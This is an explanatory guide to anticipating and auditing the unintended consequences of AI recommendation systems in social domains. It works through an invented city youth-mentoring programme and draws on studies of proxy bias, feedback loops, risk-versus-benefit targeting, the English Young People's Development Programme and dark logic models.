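# Unintended consequences of AI recommendations in social domains: how to anticipate and audit them

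## How a recommendation can meet its target and still harm a community

An AI recommendation is an AI system's output that proposes whom to serve, check or advise, what to show people, or what to do, and that a person or an organisation then acts on. Welfare offices use such outputs to pick benefit claims for inspection, child-protection services use them to pick families to visit, and social media companies use them to order the posts in a feed. A chatbot's advice on how to handle a quarrel with a sister is also a recommendation. Computer scientists use the narrower word "recommender", which *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) defines as an algorithm that suggests items or provides solutions based on users' preferences or requests. Much of what researchers have learned about recommenders also applies to a list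 of families to visit, even though those families requested nothing.

All these uses fall in social domains, such as welfare, schooling, policing or personal advice, where the outcome depends on how people respond to one another. A prediction in these domains can change the outcome it predicts. For example, a list of teenagers likely to get into trouble can change how their teachers treat them and whom they spend their afternoons with, and so whether they get into trouble.

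### A city youth programme

Take an invented city with 40 neighbourhoods and 500 teenagers aged 13 to 15 in each, 20,000 in all. Every year schools exclude 5% of them, meaning that they bar these pupils from attending, for some days or for good. That makes 1,000 teenagers a year, or 25 in an average neighbourhood. The city wants fewer exclusions and pays for group mentoring. A model built from past school records recommends 1,000 teenagers for it, and caseworkers decide on each one. (The two thousands are not the same people. Some of the recommended teenagers would have stayed in school anyway, and some of those whom schools go on to exclude never appear on the list.)

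English policy is moving in this direction. In July, *Councils ordered to improve tracking of 'phantom NEETs'* (Patel, 2026) reported that a new tool would flag teenagers at risk of dropping out, after councils could not confirm what 32,100 people aged 16 and 17 were doing. (NEET stands for "not in education, employment or training".) In November, a government review proposed that schools should have to identify pupils at risk of becoming NEET, according to *The Milburn NEET review* (Kenney, 2026). Whether or not such a tool uses AI, somebody has to ask how being flagged affects a teenager and the people around them.

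### Direct and second-order effects

If a boy learns in mentoring to walk away from fights, that is a direct effect of the recommended action. A second-order effect comes from how people, institutions or the system itself respond to the recommendation. For example, his school might drop its own counselling because the city now provides mentoring, or his teachers might start to watch him more closely.

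Second-order effects are easy to confuse with harm to third parties. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates the two, since harm to a third party can be a first-order effect. If the mentoring groups take over a sports hall, the younger children who trained there lose out immediately, without anyone having responded to the change.

The *target* is what the organisation wants to change, and the *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the system predicts or improves instead. For example, a hospital wants nobody to wait too long in its emergency department, so it counts how many patients leave within six hours. *Beyond Targets* points out that the aim was never to give everyone a six-hour wait. Managers usually call the six-hour figure itself "the target", so an organisation can report that it has met its target when it has only improved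 its proxy.

A *paradoxical effect* occurs when an intervention worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. This may have happened in an English youth programme that aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, where girls reported more pregnancies than girls in comparison areas. In public health, a *harmful externality* is harm in some other outcome, whereas economists use "externality" for a cost to third parties. Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an overarching framework*, give the example of groundwater wells in Bangladesh, which cut deaths from diarrhoeal disease but exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful concentrations of arsenic. A *spillover* is an effect on people who did not receive the intervention, such as a driver without a navigation app who is delayed by traffic that other people's apps have sent down her road. Spillovers can be good, but Stratil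 and colleagues warn that an intervention may do the most harm to people it never targeted.

### Goodhart's law and Merton's five reasons

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it this way: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, which sets out both versions, attributes the effect to changes in behaviour by both the people who use the measure and the people it measures.

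Cheating is only part of the problem. *Building less-flawed metrics* contrasts Goodhart with the social scientist Donald Campbell, who saw people exploit the metrics applied to them. Goodhart's concern was that inferences about a system break down when the rules change, which can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the city's records show that members of sports clubs rarely get excluded, so it enrols its riskiest teenagers in clubs. The pattern may disappear, because the earlier members were the children whose parents had time to drive them to practice. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though, and *Beyond Targets* notes that the studies that found perverse effects of hospital targets also found genuine improvements.

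The American sociologist Robert Merton had asked the more general question in 1936, in an essay on why purposive action has consequences that nobody foresaw. He gave five reasons:

- Ignorance. People act on partial knowledge, and in social life some of the gaps cannot be closed in time.
- Error, above all the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A mentoring scheme that succeeded with volunteers may fail with teenagers whom a caseworker has sent.
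- What Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest": wanting one result so badly that one does not look at the others.
- Basic values. People sometimes act because their values demand it, and do not consider the consequences at all.
- The prediction itself. Once people know of a forecast, it becomes a new element in the situation and can alter the course of events.

The last of these matters most for AI recommendations because nearly all of them rely on a forecast about a person, and that person or their teacher can react to it.

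Merton wrote of *unanticipated* consequences, and later writers mostly say *unintended*. *Evaluating unintended consequences*, an account of a workshop with 14 policymakers and evaluators, notes that the two are arguably different. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend the side effects but knows about them and weighs them. Similarly, a city that foresees some stigma for mentored teenagers and goes ahead has made a decision that somebody should answer for.

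### Six routes to harm

The first cause of harm is a badly chosen proxy. *Evaluating unintended consequences* mentions an initiative to raise the number of swims per square foot of pool, a figure that a council could in principle improve by closing pools. The city's model predicts recorded exclusions, which reflect how strict a school is as well as how a pupil behaves. Its list could therefore fill with teenagers from strict schools and omit a boy in serious difficulty at a lenient one. More data will not settle which proxy to use, because the choice depends on what the city values. *Limits of Optimization* argues more generally that choosing a goal is a normative decision that optimisation cannot make.

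People also react to being selected. A girl who learns that a computer has marked her as a risk may start to see herself that way, and a weekly group only for teenagers in trouble gives its members new friends who are in trouble. Stratil and colleagues cite evidence of stigma from a neighbouring field, public health, where programmes focused on obesity increased the social exclusion of people living with it.

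People can game a measure only if they know something about it. A head teacher whose school has to show fewer exclusions can ask parents to keep a child at home "for a while", which leaves no record. If a city judges caseworkers by completed placements, they have a reason to favour teenagers who would have managed without help.

Recommendations can also distort the data used to make later ones. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictive policing simulation by Ensign and colleagues, in which officers go each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, and the crimes they record there are used for the next prediction. More officers find more crime, the system sends still more officers, and in the long run the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical one. Mentored teenagers could likewise appear worse in their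 records than classmates who behave identically, because an extra adult is writing notes about them. Other recommendations prevent data from being collected. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that denies an artificial-lung treatment to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the treatment improves, the hospital will not find out, because those patients never receive it.

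This kind of feedback makes accuracy, the most common check on a model, unreliable. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would help. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model still separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before. For a simplified setting with one yes-or-no characteristic, the paper proves which way accuracy moves in a case like the city's, where nobody received mentoring before and the teenagers at highest risk receive it now. If mentoring works, the gap in outcomes between flagged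 and unflagged teenagers shrinks and the model looks less accurate. If mentoring backfires, the gap grows and the model looks more accurate. A manager who watched only accuracy might therefore scrap a helpful programme or keep a harmful one.

A recommendation can help the people it targets but cause greater harm to others. Suppose mentoring prevents 50 exclusions among the 1,000 teenagers who receive it, but the city paid for it by closing youth clubs that were open to everyone, and the closures raise the exclusion rate among the other 19,000 teenagers by 0.3 percentage points. That is 57 additional exclusions, so the city has seven more that year than it would have had without the programme. Any comparison confined to the mentored group would still show a benefit. In some domains the harm appears only when enough people follow the recommendations. Pedreschi and colleagues report a traffic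 simulation in which navigation services may increase travel time and carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers using them passes a threshold.

The sixth way a recommendation can cause harm is by changing the people who follow it. A caseworker who sees a ranked list every morning may gradually stop asking the questions she used to ask. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* describes a similar change in universities, where managers who once judged research by its content and their skilled intuition came to judge it by counts. The caseworker's change of habit harms no teenager until the list is wrong and nobody in the office is still used to noticing errors.

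### Detachment from ethical principles

The worst outcome of these routes is detachment from ethical principles, which is hard to see in performance figures. It means that recommendations, or the people acting on them, keep meeting targets but no longer follow the principles they were supposed to serve. This is a working definition. Detachment has no established measure or agreed scale, so any number offered for it measures something narrower, such as the share of approvals that a caseworker can justify from the file.

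The harm takes two forms, one of which appears in the recommendations. For example, the city may hold that places should go to the teenagers who need them most, but also report completion rates. With each yearly update, the developers might then adjust the model towards teenagers who tend to finish the course, which in practice means those with a settled home and a parent who answers the phone. Completion would rise, but places would no longer be allocated by need, even though nobody had broken a rule or written faulty code.

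Staff can also drift, by getting into the habit of accepting recommendations without checking them. During the first month, a caseworker calls the school about each name and turns down a place for a girl because an older boy who bullied her attends the same group. A year later she approves whatever appears on the screen, and she would approve that girl too. Either the model or the staff can drift while the other stays sound, and the sound one can hide the problem. Staff who still think for themselves will quietly overrule a drifting model, so its faults never show up in the figures. If the model is sound, its results don't reveal that staff have stopped checking it.

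### Why anticipation and audit both have to happen

Anticipation means reasoning, before launch, about what harm a system could do and by what steps. An audit systematically checks a system and its effects against stated criteria, using evidence that others can examine. Anticipation is worth doing even though it relies on guesses, while an audit relies on evidence.

An audit can only examine what somebody thought to record. Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating unintended consequences* observed that evaluators often have to anticipate which unintended effects are likely, and that this choice exposes them politically because no official account of the policy lists the harms to look for. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* argues that ethical judgement also needs a baseline. If the city did not count exclusions among the friends of mentored teenagers before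 the programme began, it will struggle to show afterwards that they rose. Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute because, according to the workshop paper, the most vulnerable people are the least likely to have the power to claim a harm.

People trying to anticipate harms can list dozens of plausible ones in an afternoon without learning which will occur or how large they will be. They will also miss some, particularly those that arise when separate parts of a system combine. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) sketches a scenario in which an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and his employer receives a formal report. Each component could pass a test on its own, so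 finding the harm requires someone to follow an employee's message through the whole chain while the system is in use.

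## Deciding what the system is for, whom it serves and what it is compared with

To anticipate and audit a system's unintended consequences, people need to know what it was supposed to do, so the person responsible for it should write that down before anyone trains a model. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn teams against searching their records for something they can predict accurately and only then looking for a use. They want the team to discuss goals and risks with the people concerned before it looks at any data. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose questions for that discussion, drawing on validity theory, which deals with whether a test measures what its users believe it measures. The team's answers record why it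 thought a prediction would suit the task.

### The written statement

The city's statement fits on one page and has five entries:

- Target. Fewer teenagers lose schooling through exclusion, in the whole city and not only among those who get a mentor.
- Proxy. A recorded exclusion within 12 months of the recommendation.
- Decision-maker. A caseworker, who can turn down a name on the list or add one that is missing. The teenager and a parent then decide whether to accept.
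- Affected people. The 1,000 recommended teenagers and their families, the other 19,000 teenagers, the younger children who used to train in the sports hall, and the teachers who find out who is on the list.
- Alternative without the system. Teachers nominate 1,000 pupils for the same mentoring.

The entry on the decision-maker should describe what happens in the office. If a caseworker has to get through 100 names in a morning, the model's output determines which teenagers are chosen, even if the organisation chart assigns that decision to the caseworker. The alternative matters because a system that does some harm may still do less than the arrangement it replaced, while a helpful one may help less than that arrangement did. The same page is a good start on an impact assessment where the law requires one.

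### From a prediction to an outcome

Evaluators of public programmes use a *programme logic diagram* to connect an organisation's resources and activities with the results it hopes for, and Liu and colleagues apply the idea to predictive systems. For the youth programme, the diagram is a single chain:

school records → risk score → list of 1,000 → caseworker's decision → family's answer → mentoring → behaviour at school → head teacher's decision → fewer exclusions → more teenagers finishing school

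Any of these arrows can fail while the others hold. The usual accuracy test only compares the risk score with later exclusions, so it doesn't check the steps in between. Liu and colleagues collected deployments with very mixed results, and it helps to ask which arrow may have failed in each one.

In a large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that suggested the employment programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, so the quality of the estimates made little difference.

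Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils may leave school early. In an observational study, it appeared to have little or no effect on how pupils fared, although the study cannot rule out a modest benefit because the warnings were not assigned at random. The effect may have been weak because a warning does not give a school more counsellors to help the pupils it identifies.

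A randomised trial tested an advising programme called MAAPS on 10,946 students at 11 universities, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*. Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS* reports no significant effect across the full sample on graduation or on persistence (whether students stay enrolled). A secondary analysis of Georgia State University, the only university to run the programme for all six years, found that it raised the graduation rate there by seven percentage points after six years. An exploratory analysis of the full sample found that students who were the first in their family to attend university had a persistence rate two points lower with the programme than without it.

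The prediction was also only part of what the students received. Dedicated advisers helped them choose courses and drew up degree plans, and *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes the algorithmic warnings as working alongside advising meetings. Georgia State's result is therefore evidence for years of intensive advising combined with warnings, and it cannot show what the warnings added.

The city will face the same ambiguity. If mentored teenagers do better than similar teenagers who got no mentoring, mentoring works, but the model may have contributed nothing. To find out whether the model is worth paying for, the city has to compare the results of mentoring the 1,000 teenagers the model picks with the results of mentoring the 1,000 whom teachers would have nominated.

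### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to help pick patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores that one widely used algorithm gave 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

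The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients at the 97th percentile of its scores had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

The bias came from using cost as a proxy for illness. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost in the coming year about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the predictions understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including barriers that keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor and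 Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated swapping patients across the 97th-percentile line. They exchanged a white patient just above the line for a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

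Retrained models selected a smaller share of Black patients than the swaps did, because the swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate in advance. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for the model that predicted total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost and 26.7% for chronic conditions. The patients picked by the chronic-conditions model accounted for less of the hospital's spending than those picked by the total-cost model (12.1% against 16.5%), but for more of its patients' active chronic conditions (14.8% against 10.5%).

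Doctors helped decide who enrolled, but they did little to correct the list. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw among patients with the same scores. Other organisations that rely on staff to catch a bad proxy may also find that little gets corrected.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new proxy that combined cost with health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses than illnesses. The new proxy may therefore still understate need among the people with the worst access to care.

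The city can run a similar check on recorded exclusions. It could ask youth workers to assess 100 teenagers from strict schools and 100 from lenient ones without seeing the model's scores. If they judge the teenagers at lenient schools to be in worse trouble than those with the same score at strict schools, the model is partly predicting school policy.

### Targeting by risk or by benefit

Even a perfect measure of need can send help to the wrong people. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would gain most from extra care, and the city is assuming something similar about teenagers. Take two groups of 1,000 teenagers, with 1,000 mentoring places to give out:

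| Group | Risk of exclusion without mentoring | Risk with mentoring | Exclusions prevented by 1,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 40% | 38% | 20 |
| Moderate risk | 15% | 9% | 60 |

A weekly group may do little for a boy who has stopped sleeping and whose mother is seriously ill, but a lot for a girl who keeps losing her temper with one teacher. If so, the city prevents three times as many exclusions by passing over the teenagers at highest risk. A more accurate risk model would not help, because it would pick out the 40% group even more reliably.

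Liu and colleagues express the distinction in the notation of causal inference. X is what the city knows about a teenager. Y(0) is 1 if a school would exclude the teenager without mentoring and 0 if not, and Y(1) is the same outcome with mentoring. *Risk* is the average of Y(0) among teenagers with the same X, written E[Y(0) | X]. *Benefit* is the average reduction from mentoring in that group, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. The highest-risk group has a risk of 0.40 and a benefit of 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02, while the moderate-risk group has a risk of 0.15 and a benefit of 0.06. Many models in use predict neither, because they learn from past outcomes regardless of what help people had at the time. A teenager who was already getting help may therefore look safe only because of that help.

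A person's risk of a bad outcome can be unrelated to how much they would gain from help. Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. The model predicted the length of claims better than earlier models, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

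Predicting risk is sometimes enough to decide what to do. A forecast of rain is all you need to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because umbrellas work for everyone and carrying one does not change the weather. Liu and colleagues think that a Los Angeles scheme that uses predictions to offer cash to people about to become homeless may come close to this, because if the money nearly always works, it matters little who would gain slightly more. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) are more sceptical and report in *Against Predictive Optimization* that they found no real policy problem where a forecast alone was enough to choose the best action. Predicted risk is not enough to decide who should get mentoring, since its effect depends on the teenager, the mentor and the rest of the group.

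There are still good reasons to target by risk. Many people believe that help should go first to those in most trouble, even if it achieves less. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody observes the same teenager both with and without mentoring. If the city mentors only the highest-risk group, it can't learn from its records how the moderate-risk group would have responded. The 2 and 6 points in the table are invented, and a real city would need a trial to estimate its own figures.

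Once the city has such figures, it can calculate how its principles affect the number of exclusions it prevents. Moving one place from the moderate-risk to the highest-risk group prevents 0.04 fewer exclusions, so moving 25 places results in one more exclusion. If the city reserves 250 places for the highest-risk group and gives the other 750 to the moderate-risk group, it prevents 5 + 45 = 50 exclusions instead of 60. Councillors could then debate whether helping the highest-risk group justifies 10 more exclusions, which some would accept and others would not.

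Another decision is how to turn scores into places, which doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Moon and Guha (2026) argue that research on public-sector rankings should examine the design of the ranking as well as the model. One ranking for the whole city could put 100 places in one neighbourhood and none in another, whereas a quota of 25 per neighbourhood would pass over some teenagers with higher scores.

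### Community well-being as an objective

So far the city has counted exclusions one teenager at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that making the best choice for each individual does not always produce the best result for the group. A company that hires whoever is likely to sell the most may lose sales in the long run if its new staff are rude to customers and cannot get along with one another. Likewise, the teenagers who would each gain most from mentoring may be a bad group to bring together every week.

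The city should therefore also set objectives for the neighbourhood. It could count exclusions and unexplained absences among all 500 teenagers there, and ask them in an anonymous survey whether they feel safe at school and have an adult they can turn to. Counting absences would expose head teachers who send pupils home without recording an exclusion.

It is more transparent to have the system reduce exclusions, with a minimum set for each of the other measures, than to have it maximise a single well-being score that combines them all. A single score requires the developer to decide, for example, how many points on the safety survey are worth one exclusion, which is a political decision that few people will notice.

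However, neighbourhood figures are noisy. An average neighbourhood has 25 mentoring places and 25 exclusions a year. Even if every place went to the moderate-risk group, mentoring would prevent only 1.5 of those exclusions, while chance typically moves the yearly count by about five. Unless the change is large, the city will have to pool figures from many neighbourhoods to detect it.

### Whether to use a predictive system at all

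Wang and colleagues argue that the city should presume its system illegitimate until it has shown otherwise. They criticize *predictive optimization*, which means using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Three of the seven flaws they list are already familiar: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the proxy doesn't match what it is meant to measure, and people adapt to the measure. The other four are that training data rarely match the setting where the model is used, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that technical adjustments cannot remove unequal performance between groups, and that a proper way to contest decisions uses up the savings that were supposed to justify the system.

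They looked for these flaws in eight systems, including one that scores families for child-protection investigations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. In many cases that evidence comes from a closely related system or from the researchers' own reasoning. They also chose systems with serious consequences, so the result may not apply to systems with less at stake. They conclude that developers and the organisations that use these systems should have to show that the systems do no harm, instead of leaving critics to show that they do.

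The obvious reply is to ask what would happen without the algorithm. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), Johnson and Zhang examined American waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding, and found that the usual alternative to an algorithm is a set of rules written by hand rather than an official who judges each case freely. Such rules reduce need to crude categories, such as income below a threshold, and an influential interest group can get its own category added. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that a simple formula can often match machine learning and that officials could test their rules too. Where nobody can predict well, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

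Two randomised trials in child protection support the reply. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. Teams with the score also investigated fewer of the Black children with low predicted risk, without a detectable increase in harm, though Black children made up only about 4% of the sample.

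The tool closely resembles the Allegheny one that Wang and colleagues criticise, so the result deserves weight. But the result comes from teams using a score, and they did not simply follow it. They also knew the current allegation, which the model did not use, and the score seems to have drawn their attention to what had changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse, but they could not test this directly because the law did not allow decisions based only on the score.

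The other trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and cases handled by supervisors with access to scores had fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Later reports are weaker evidence than injuries because they depend on someone noticing maltreatment and reporting it.

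These trials show that officials can do worse without a score than with one. They also show that a developer can supply the proof Wang and colleagues demand by testing a tool against what staff would have done without it. They do not supply that proof for the city, whose caseworkers work through a ranked list alone instead of discussing each case as a team. Wang and colleagues would ask less of a system that hands out opportunities than of one that imposes burdens. Mentoring is meant as an opportunity, but it also burdens a teenager who gets a reputation as a troublemaker from it, so the city should hold itself to the stricter standard.

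### The principle table

A target and a comparison do not settle how the city may treat people along the way. A *principle table* does that by turning each ethical principle into a requirement, a measure, a limit and a person who answers for it. (The name is not a standard one.) Without a measure and a limit, nobody can say when the city has broken a principle such as "we respect families' choices". The city's table has five rows:

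| Principle | Requirement | Measure | Limit | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The teenager and a parent agree before a mentor sees the file | Dated consent forms, and calls to 50 families a term | Every form in place, and at least 45 of the 50 families knew they could refuse | Programme director |
| No worse treatment for refusing | No school or city service holds a refusal against a family | Search of school files and exclusion letters for any mention of a refusal | None | Schools liaison officer |
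| Equal access | Teenagers in similar difficulty have a similar chance of an offer, whatever their school | Offer rates among teenagers whom youth workers judge to be in serious difficulty without seeing the score | The rate at strict or lenient schools, whichever is lower, is at least 80% of the other | Head of data |
| Right to reasons | A family that asks gets a specific reason and can correct the record behind it | Share of requests that get a full answer within ten working days | At least 95% | Casework manager |
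| No gain at others' expense | Mentoring does not push up exclusions among other teenagers | Estimated extra exclusions among the other 19,000 | Fewer than half the number prevented among the 1,000 | Director of children's services |

The limits are value judgements, and the city should be able to defend each one. The 80% figure comes from a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rule that the acceptance rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The long road to fairer algorithms*). The last row allows for only half the benefit because the teenagers who might lose out never agreed to take the risk.

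The numbers are too small to check for retaliation by comparing exclusion rates. If 200 families refuse and their children have a 15% risk of exclusion, schools will exclude about 30 of the children even without retaliation, and chance could easily make that 20 or 40. A head teacher could punish several families without visibly changing the rate, but one exclusion letter that mentions a refusal is enough to start an inquiry.

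The right to reasons will probably be the most demanding to meet. Wang and colleagues set a high standard: people should be able to see the data about them and learn how the model used it, and someone must be able to review and correct the decision. Telling a mother that "the system identified your son as high risk" doesn't meet that standard. If she is told instead that "he missed 14 days last term and had two suspensions", she can check those facts, and she may know that he spent ten of those days in hospital.

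Principles can also conflict. If families at some schools refuse more often than families at others, perhaps because they have had bad experiences with the city's social workers, equalising enrolments would require staff to pressure reluctant families. The equal-access row therefore counts offers rather than enrolments.

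## Listing the ways it could do harm before launch

The city's statement explains how mentoring should reduce exclusions. Before launch, somebody also has to work out how it could increase them or cause a different harm. A *dark logic model* is a written, step-by-step account of how an intervention could cause harm. Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) proposed the method in *'Dark logic'* after an English youth programme much like the city's had surprised its evaluators.

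### The Young People's Development Programme

England's Department of Health funded this programme from 2004 to 2007. Teachers and other professionals referred 13- to 15-year-olds they considered at risk of teenage pregnancy, drug or alcohol misuse, or exclusion from school. Twenty-seven existing youth projects gave these teenagers mentoring, sport, arts, extra education, and advice on sex and drugs, for an average of 173 hours over 40 weeks. As the city plans to do, the programme selected individuals by their predicted risk and brought them together, though it didn't use an algorithm to choose them.

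Wiggins, Bonell and colleagues (2009), in *Health outcomes of youth development programme in England*, compared the 27 sites with 27 others in similar areas. Among girls who answered the follow-up questionnaires, 38 of 244 in the programme reported a pregnancy (16%), against 13 of 202 in the comparison group (6%). After adjustment for differences in background, the odds of pregnancy (the number of girls who reported one divided by the number who did not) were 3.55 times as high in the programme. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.32 to 9.50, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest increase to a very large one. Bonell and colleagues describe the result as nearly four times as many pregnancies, although the unadjusted percentages differ by a factor of about two and a half.

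The programme also aimed to reduce exclusions. About nine months in, 33% of the girls in it reported a temporary exclusion during the previous six months, compared with 15% of girls in the comparison group. The gap was no longer statistically significant at the second follow-up, 18 months after the start. There was no clear harm to boys.

Most of the young people, staff and parents rated the programme highly. CYP Now's *The National Youth Agency YPDP shows how to engage vulnerable young people* reported that it had reduced temporary exclusions, contact with the police and aspirations to become a teenage parent. Related measures in the questionnaires did fall during the first nine months, but they fell further in the comparison group:

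| Share of respondents | Programme, start → nine months | Comparison, start → nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary exclusion in the past six months | 44% → 35% | 38% → 24% |
| Contact with the police in the past six months | 53% → 45% | 53% → 42% |
| Expects to be a parent by age 20 | 48% → 34% | 50% → 30% |

These are raw figures for the people who answered each time, and the differences between the groups may be partly due to chance. Still, an evaluation without a comparison group would probably have reported success.

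The evidence of harm has weaknesses too. The evaluators could not randomise sites, because the department had chosen them by competitive tender. They could not randomise individuals either, because groups of young people were to join together. Youth workers at comparison sites sometimes recruited teenagers who were merely "vulnerable". Well under half of each group completed the second follow-up, so the results could partly reflect who was easiest to trace. Giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out made the estimated effect on pregnancy larger, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. On the other hand, the programme's sites had won their funding partly on quality, which should have biased the results in the programme's favour. The evaluators concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful, which seems fair, though the harm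 remains uncertain.

They offered two explanations afterwards. One is *labelling*, in which teenagers whom adults treat as a problem may come to expect less of themselves. The other is that the groups introduced teenagers to friends who took more risks, which researchers call *deviancy training*. For example, a boy tells the group how he walked out of a maths lesson, everybody laughs, and he learns that walking out earns respect. Bonell and colleagues point to drug-prevention programmes that seem to have increased drug use in this way, and to evidence that loosely structured sessions make it more likely.

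But the evaluators had not written down any hypotheses about harm beforehand, so they could not test either explanation properly. A few parents said that putting badly behaved children together might spread the behaviour. However, labelling should have been worse in projects that schools required teenagers to attend, and Wiggins and colleagues found no difference in outcomes between those projects and voluntary ones. Neither explanation accounts for why only girls seemed to suffer.

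Evaluators often leave harm out of their plans. In April 2014 Bonell and colleagues checked 43 protocols for studies that the main British funder of public health evaluations had supported since 2010. Fourteen did not mention harm. Another 17 considered only whether the intervention might worsen the outcomes it was meant to improve. The remaining 12 planned to look for other harms, and only one study planned to investigate how harm came about.

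### Building a dark logic model

The team starts with the intended chain, which the city has already drawn, from school records to more teenagers finishing school. It then looks for ways each step could go wrong. Bonell and colleagues recommend three approaches and illustrate them with the youth programme.

One way to list possible harms is to use theory about how people act within the rules and resources around them. The government had set targets for recruiting and keeping participants, but had put less emphasis on following the programme's design. Research on public-sector targets suggests that managers will find a convenient way to meet them. Several projects did so by working with schools to take disaffected pupils during the school day. Theories of labelling suggest that a pupil whom the school sends elsewhere may then conclude that it has given up on her.

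The team can also compare the plan with similar programmes, including some that worked and some that did harm. The English programme drew on the Carrera programme in New York, which had reportedly reduced pregnancies. Carrera recruited in deprived areas but did not select teenagers for their own risky behaviour, and some programmes that did had made matters worse. This comparison would have raised the suspicion before launch that selecting teenagers by individual risk could do harm. It would not have proved it, since Carrera also ran for up to three years instead of one, and later attempts to replicate it in the United States showed no benefit.

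Finally, the team should consult people who know the place. Early conversations with the managers of the youth projects might have revealed that staff were extremely anxious about recruitment targets and that many saw the programme mainly as a way to fund work they already did.

Bonell and colleagues already knew how the programme had turned out when they applied their method to it, so the example shows how to build a dark logic model but not how often such a model would predict a harm correctly. They accept that some harms will surprise evaluators even with this method. They also point out that evaluators may have to tell participants which harms they have anticipated, which makes consent better informed but could lead participants to over-report those harms.

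### The CONSEQUENT checklist

Bonell and colleagues limit "harm" to harm suffered by those who receive the intervention. For the city, that would leave out the other 19,000 teenagers. The CONSEQUENT framework by Stratil and colleagues casts a wider net, with eight domains in which an intervention can have unintended consequences. It comes from public health, so some domains need translating:

| Domain | A question for the city |
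|---|---|
| Health | Do mentored teenagers sleep worse, drink more or feel ashamed? |
| Health system (here, other services too) | Do school counsellors and youth workers lose time or funding? |
| Human rights | Who can see a teenager's file, and does anyone treat them worse because of it? |
| Acceptability and adherence | Do families start to avoid other city services? |
| Equality and equity | Do some schools or groups gain far less than others? |
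| Social and institutional | What happens to friendships, lessons, safety and trust in the school? |
| Economic and resource-related | Do parents lose working hours or pay for transport? |
| Ecological | Does the programme add many car journeys? |

The last question probably won't reveal any harms here, so the team can drop it after a minute, but it might be the most important one for a navigation app.

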